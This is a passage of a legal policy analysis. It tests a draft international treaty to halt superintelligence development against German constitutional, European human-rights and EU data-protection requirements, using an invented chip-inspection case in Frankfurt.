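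I doubt that the Basic Law demands more than that for honest errors, since the minimum standard requires an effective sanction, not full compensation. The governments could still be more generous, for example by paying a modest fixed sum for each month of wrongly withheld deliveries, without requiring proof of fault. That would spare small companies a long argument about lost profits.

A judgment does little for the claimant if immunity prevents its enforcement. The Patent Organisation's founding states made an exception to its immunity for certain arbitration awards, and national authorities can enforce judgments of the European Schools' Complaints Board. The charter should likewise exclude tribunal judgments from the Inspectorate's immunity, and require member states to top up its budget when an award exceeds what it can pay.

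### Lawyers and secret evidence

Most chip disputes would depend on counts, photographs and the company's own records, so the charter can let the company appoint any qualified lawyer from any member state.

If an inspection began with a satellite image or an informant, the tribunal could use security-cleared counsel. The worst way to choose them would be from a short list written by the Inspectorate, because the Inspectorate is the defendant and would be choosing its opponent's lawyers. The company should be able to nominate its own lawyer for clearance, and the tribunal should decide on the application within a fixed time, after hearing any government that objects. A refusal would need reasons that the judges can check. Large companies would probably keep a few cleared lawyers ready, so a public fund should help smaller companies and individual engineers find one.

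The uncleared lawyer would stay in charge of the rest of the case. As in *A. and Others*, the company would have to know enough of the allegation to instruct its cleared lawyer. To have something to investigate, it would need to be told, for example, that it is accused of concealing 800 chips at another site in March, not just that it breached the treaty. If a government will not let the company know even that much, the tribunal should decide the case without that government's evidence. Some real breaches will then go unproved, and the Inspectorate would have to return to the site to look for evidence it can disclose.

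## Worked example: testing a draft AI treaty against the conditions

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one of the few proposals for AI inspection with numbered articles that a court could examine. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The drafters describe their text as an illustration, admit they are not well versed in international law, and expect governments to rewrite it. They did not write it to satisfy European judges, so failing a test here would not be an argument against the halt itself.

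### What the draft provides

The treaty would create the International Superintelligence Agency, or ISIA. All member states would sit in its Conference. An Executive Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would approve challenge inspections and appoint the Director-General. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start.

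Inspections would be continuous. States must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the ISIA would verify on site how the operator uses each one. Its methods "may include, but are not limited to" inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared jobs at an ISIA facility. If these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. For a reported run, ISIA staff get supervised access to all the data, with safeguards against copying, and can request copies of the model. They can pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" until they consider it safe, with no time limit.

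Article IX allows embedded auditors in "selected high-risk organizations", such as former AI research companies. The ISIA could also interview researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. The article does not limit how long auditors may stay or what they may read.

Under Article X, a challenge inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and a majority of the Executive Council. The state where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from the ISIA or any member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. The accusing state and the inspected state must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

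The same article protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. States must prevent retaliation and offer asylum, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop anyone from reporting. The ISIA may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.

The confidentiality rules are weaker. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information, and a separate provision covers commercial and industrial secrets. But if the ISIA decides that a declared run broke the treaty, it must give every member state enough information to judge for itself.

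Only states can bring disputes. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Executive Council. The Council can restrict AI activities, demand that the accused state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes on data centres.

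The draft gives companies and individuals no recourse against any of this, and no way to contest a finding. A state may appeal if the ISIA takes too long to approve a run, but only to the Director-General or the Council. Researchers and organisations can ask the ISIA which research the treaty restricts, and whistleblowers can report violations to the ISIA.

### An invented inspection in Frankfurt

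This case and all its numbers are invented. The operator near Frankfurt is a German company with 300 employees that also trains models. Its entry in the ISIA's register lists 320 H100 chips. The company has reported a training run of 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold and takes about 39 days on 256 chips. The other 64 chips are at the manufacturer for repair. The draft requires states to give the ISIA 14 days' notice before any chip moves. The company told the responsible German authority about the shipment, but the authority forgot to notify the ISIA.

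Another member state receives a tip that the company is hiding chips, and the Council approves a challenge inspection. Germany orders the company to open the building and gives it 12 hours' notice. The ISIA's inspectors count 256 chips and copy the compute logs and the messages of all 300 employees.

Ten days later the Council finds a violation. It reasons that 64 hidden chips would have added a quarter to the run's computation, bringing the total to about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Council orders the run suspended under its power to restrict AI activities, and a German authority passes the order on to the company. Each day of suspension costs the company €40,000 in idle chips, salaries and penalties owed to a customer.

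The repair receipts would clear the company, but only Germany can present them to the Council. To do so, the German government would have to admit that its own authority lost the notice.

### Three tests of the same case

| | Karlsruhe | Strasbourg | EU data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is at issue | German authorities, including parliament | Germany | Whoever sends the data: the company or the German escort |
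| Main question | If Germany transferred sovereign powers, did it secure the minimum standard of effective legal protection? | Did Germany violate the Convention, and does the Bosphorus presumption help it? | Was there a legal ground for the transfer, with essentially equivalent protection? |
| Earliest challenge | Once parliament has passed the act of approval | After the German courts have ruled | Before the EU joins the treaty, or at the first transfer |
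| Is one case enough? | Usually not: there must be a structural deficit | Yes | Yes |
| Likely answer | The draft fails wherever the ISIA acts directly | Violation, unless German courts review the search and the suspension | Transfer of the messages unlawful |

The company could not get the Council's finding set aside by suing the ISIA in a German court. The European Patent Office reported a similar case in Munich, where a claimant asked an administrative court to set aside the revocation of a patent, and the judges held that German courts had no jurisdiction. The draft does not mention immunity for the ISIA, but German courts would probably still lack jurisdiction because the Council's finding is not an act of German public authority.

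The company also could not complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Council had ignored its receipts because, as Wolters Kluwer points out, only German courts can violate the constitutional right to be heard. The Court could review the suspension, which a German authority passed on, but only after the company had challenged that authority's order in the administrative courts.

The act of approval is the more serious problem. Whether the draft transfers sovereign powers is a matter of judgement, because it often does not specify who gives orders to whom. A pause order, for example, might go to Germany or straight to the company. Entry to the site is not a transfer, since the inspected state grants it. The clearest transfer is the power of ISIA officials to search people leaving the site, because they could search an engineer on her way home without a German order. If the court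 agreed that this was a transfer, the rest would follow from settled law. The draft has no tribunal, and a council of governments is not an independent court. This defect is in the text and would affect every case, so it is a structural deficit.

Such a ruling could keep Germany out for years. The Bundestag adopted the first act approving the Unified Patent Court in March 2017, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared the act void almost three years later. Opponents then challenged the replacement act too, as the Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) records.

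In Strasbourg, Germany would argue that the treaty left it no choice. The text supports this, because access "must be granted" and each state must carry out its other obligations. But the ISIA offers no comparable protection of rights, so the presumption would not apply and the judges would review Germany's conduct in the ordinary way. Copying 300 people's messages would clearly violate the Convention if no judge had authorised it and none could fully review it afterwards. The outcome on the suspension would depend on what the German courts had done. If they treated the Council's finding as binding, Germany would probably lose, as Switzerland did in *Al-Dulimi*. If they looked at the receipts, they would probably set the suspension aside, and the company's remaining complaint in Strasbourg would mainly concern its losses.

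Under EU data law, transferring the compute logs might be defensible. A German statute could require the company to hand them over, and the exception for important public interests might cover a single inspection. Transferring the messages would be much harder to defend. The ISIA would have no adequacy decision and no agreement with appropriate safeguards, and the inspectors did not need 300 mailboxes to look for 64 chips. The data protection authority for Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, could order the company to stop the transfer, but it could not make the ISIA return what it had already taken.

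### The draft against each requirement

In the table, "settled" means that the courts have decided the rule and there is little doubt about how it applies to the draft. "Judgement" means that a court could reasonably disagree. "Silent" means that the draft has no provision on the point.

| Requirement | Source | What the draft provides | Verdict | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National officials give the orders, unless a tribunal can review the ISIA's own | Basic Law, Article 24(1) | States grant entry; ISIA and foreign officials may search people leaving; pause orders name no addressee | Fails on searches, silent on pauses (judgement) | One sentence reserving orders and searches to national officials |
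| A court can review the inspection | *Colas Est*, *Italgomme* | A majority vote of the Council | Silent (settled) | Access to a national court, and a clause respecting constitutional limits on searches |
| Written reasons and scope on arrival | *Italgomme*, *Deutsche Bahn* | The Council considers "credible information"; the company gets no reasons | Silent (settled) | A two-page decision for the company |
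| Legal privilege and the right to silence | *Vinci*, *Orkem*, *Saunders* | Nothing | Silent (settled) | Sealing of disputed files; no use of compelled answers against staff |
| A hearing before the finding | EU Charter, Article 41, by analogy | Five days for the accused state, none for the company | Fails (judgement) | The evidence and the same five days for the company |
| An independent tribunal for fact and law | *Solange II*, the 2022 patent order | The Council decides disputes between states | Fails where the ISIA acts directly (settled) | A tribunal open to anyone a decision directly affects |
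| Relief before judgment | German case law on effective protection | Pauses last until the ISIA considers the run safe | Fails (judgement) | Pauses lapse after ten days unless the Council confirms them; a duty judge can lift them |
| Compensation | The 2022 patent order, on effective sanctions | Nothing | Silent (judgement) | Liability for serious errors |
| A closed list of records | Opinion 1/15 | Open-ended lists of methods, and no list of records | Fails (settled) | An annex naming each type of record |
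| Limits on passing personal data on | Opinion 1/15 | Relevant findings go to the Council; evidence of a breach in a declared run goes to all states | Fails (settled) | Reports without personal data |
| Data rights and independent oversight | *Schrems II* | Nothing | Silent (settled) | Binding data rules and a board that can enforce them |
| Protection of trade secrets | *AKZO Chemie* | A general duty of protection, but states must supply copies of models on request | Passes in part (judgement) | Models stay on site; notice before disclosure |
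| Protection of whistleblowers | *Adams* | Anonymous channels, asylum and a ban on retaliation | Passes (judgement) | Compensation if the ISIA exposes someone |

The draft has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also leaves most company rights to national law. Germany filled the gaps in that convention with a statute on escorts, warrants and liability, and could do the same here. A new statute would fill most of the draft's gaps on the inspection itself. But it could not make the Council hear the company, make other states treat the finding as corrected, or control what the ISIA did with the messages once they had left Germany.

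In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a successor, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits on training. The successor bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility and no longer mentions monitoring researchers' whereabouts. Both changes would help under EU data law.

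Other changes would make the conditions harder to meet. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and would receive, unfiltered, everything the technical staff collect. The Commission could hardly find that equivalent to EU protection. Inspectors representing each of the two countries would also have to give written approval for every run above 10²² FLOP. In Frankfurt, this would give two foreign governments a veto over a German company's work. Article 24(1) of the Basic Law allows transfers of sovereign powers to international organisations, but it is doubtful that this provision covers such a veto. As before, only states could bring disputes.

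### The same inspection under a repaired treaty

With the repairs in place, the German escort uses the 12 hours' notice to get a warrant from a judge. On arrival, the escort hands the company a two-page decision that names the suspicion and limits the inspection to chips, compute logs and delivery records. The inspectors again count 256 chips. At the ISIA's request, the German authority pauses the run on the first day.

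The inspectors run an agreed program on the logs and take away only the totals. They leave the 300 mailboxes alone. The escort seals the logistics manager's messages about chip deliveries and leaves them on site, in case the company's explanation turns out to be false.

The company sees the count that evening and produces the repair receipts the next day. The ISIA checks the 64 serial numbers with the manufacturer, and on the fourth day Germany lifts the pause. The three-day suspension has cost the company €120,000, which it can try to recover from Germany because a German authority lost the notice. Under the original text, the suspension had no end date. If Germany had taken 180 days to persuade the Council, the company would have lost €7.2 million.

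If the manufacturer cannot find the chips, the Council might confirm the pause, and the company would go to the tribunal's duty judge. The judge could let the run continue if inspectors watched the 256 chips and their network connections, because those chips alone would stay below the ban's threshold. A full judgment might take six months.

The repairs add some delay, but less than one might expect. If the tip was right and the 64 chips are running somewhere else, they could complete about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP during a five-day hearing at the speeds the drafters assume, which is less than 3% of the banned amount. A large undeclared site is more dangerous. With 10,000 chips, a run could exceed the banned amount in about 28 hours, so even the draft's 24-hour deadline for access is barely fast enough. A pause at such a site has to come before the hearing. The repaired text allows this, and in the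 Frankfurt case the run stops ten days earlier than under the original draft.

How much harm comes from disclosing secret evidence depends on the evidence. In Frankfurt the harm is small, because the inspectors' own count replaces the tip and nobody has to reveal who supplied it. It would be greater if a finding rested only on intercepted messages, because some governments would withhold such intelligence rather than disclose the core of it to the company.

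The tribunal would be the largest regular expense. As a rough guess, a tribunal and data protection office with 50 people, at €250,000 each including overheads, would cost €12.5 million a year. The draft bases contributions on the UN scale, under which Germany pays about 6%, so Germany would contribute about €750,000 a year. Compensation could cost far more, especially if an inspector leaked a valuable model. An ombuds service like the one the EPO (2023) set up for its users could resolve simple mistakes, such as a lost notice, without a lawsuit.

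The repairs would have to be in the text before states sign it, because Article XIV of the draft lets a single member state block any amendment to the main text. A government that benefited from a false finding against a foreign competitor would have little reason to vote for adding a tribunal later.
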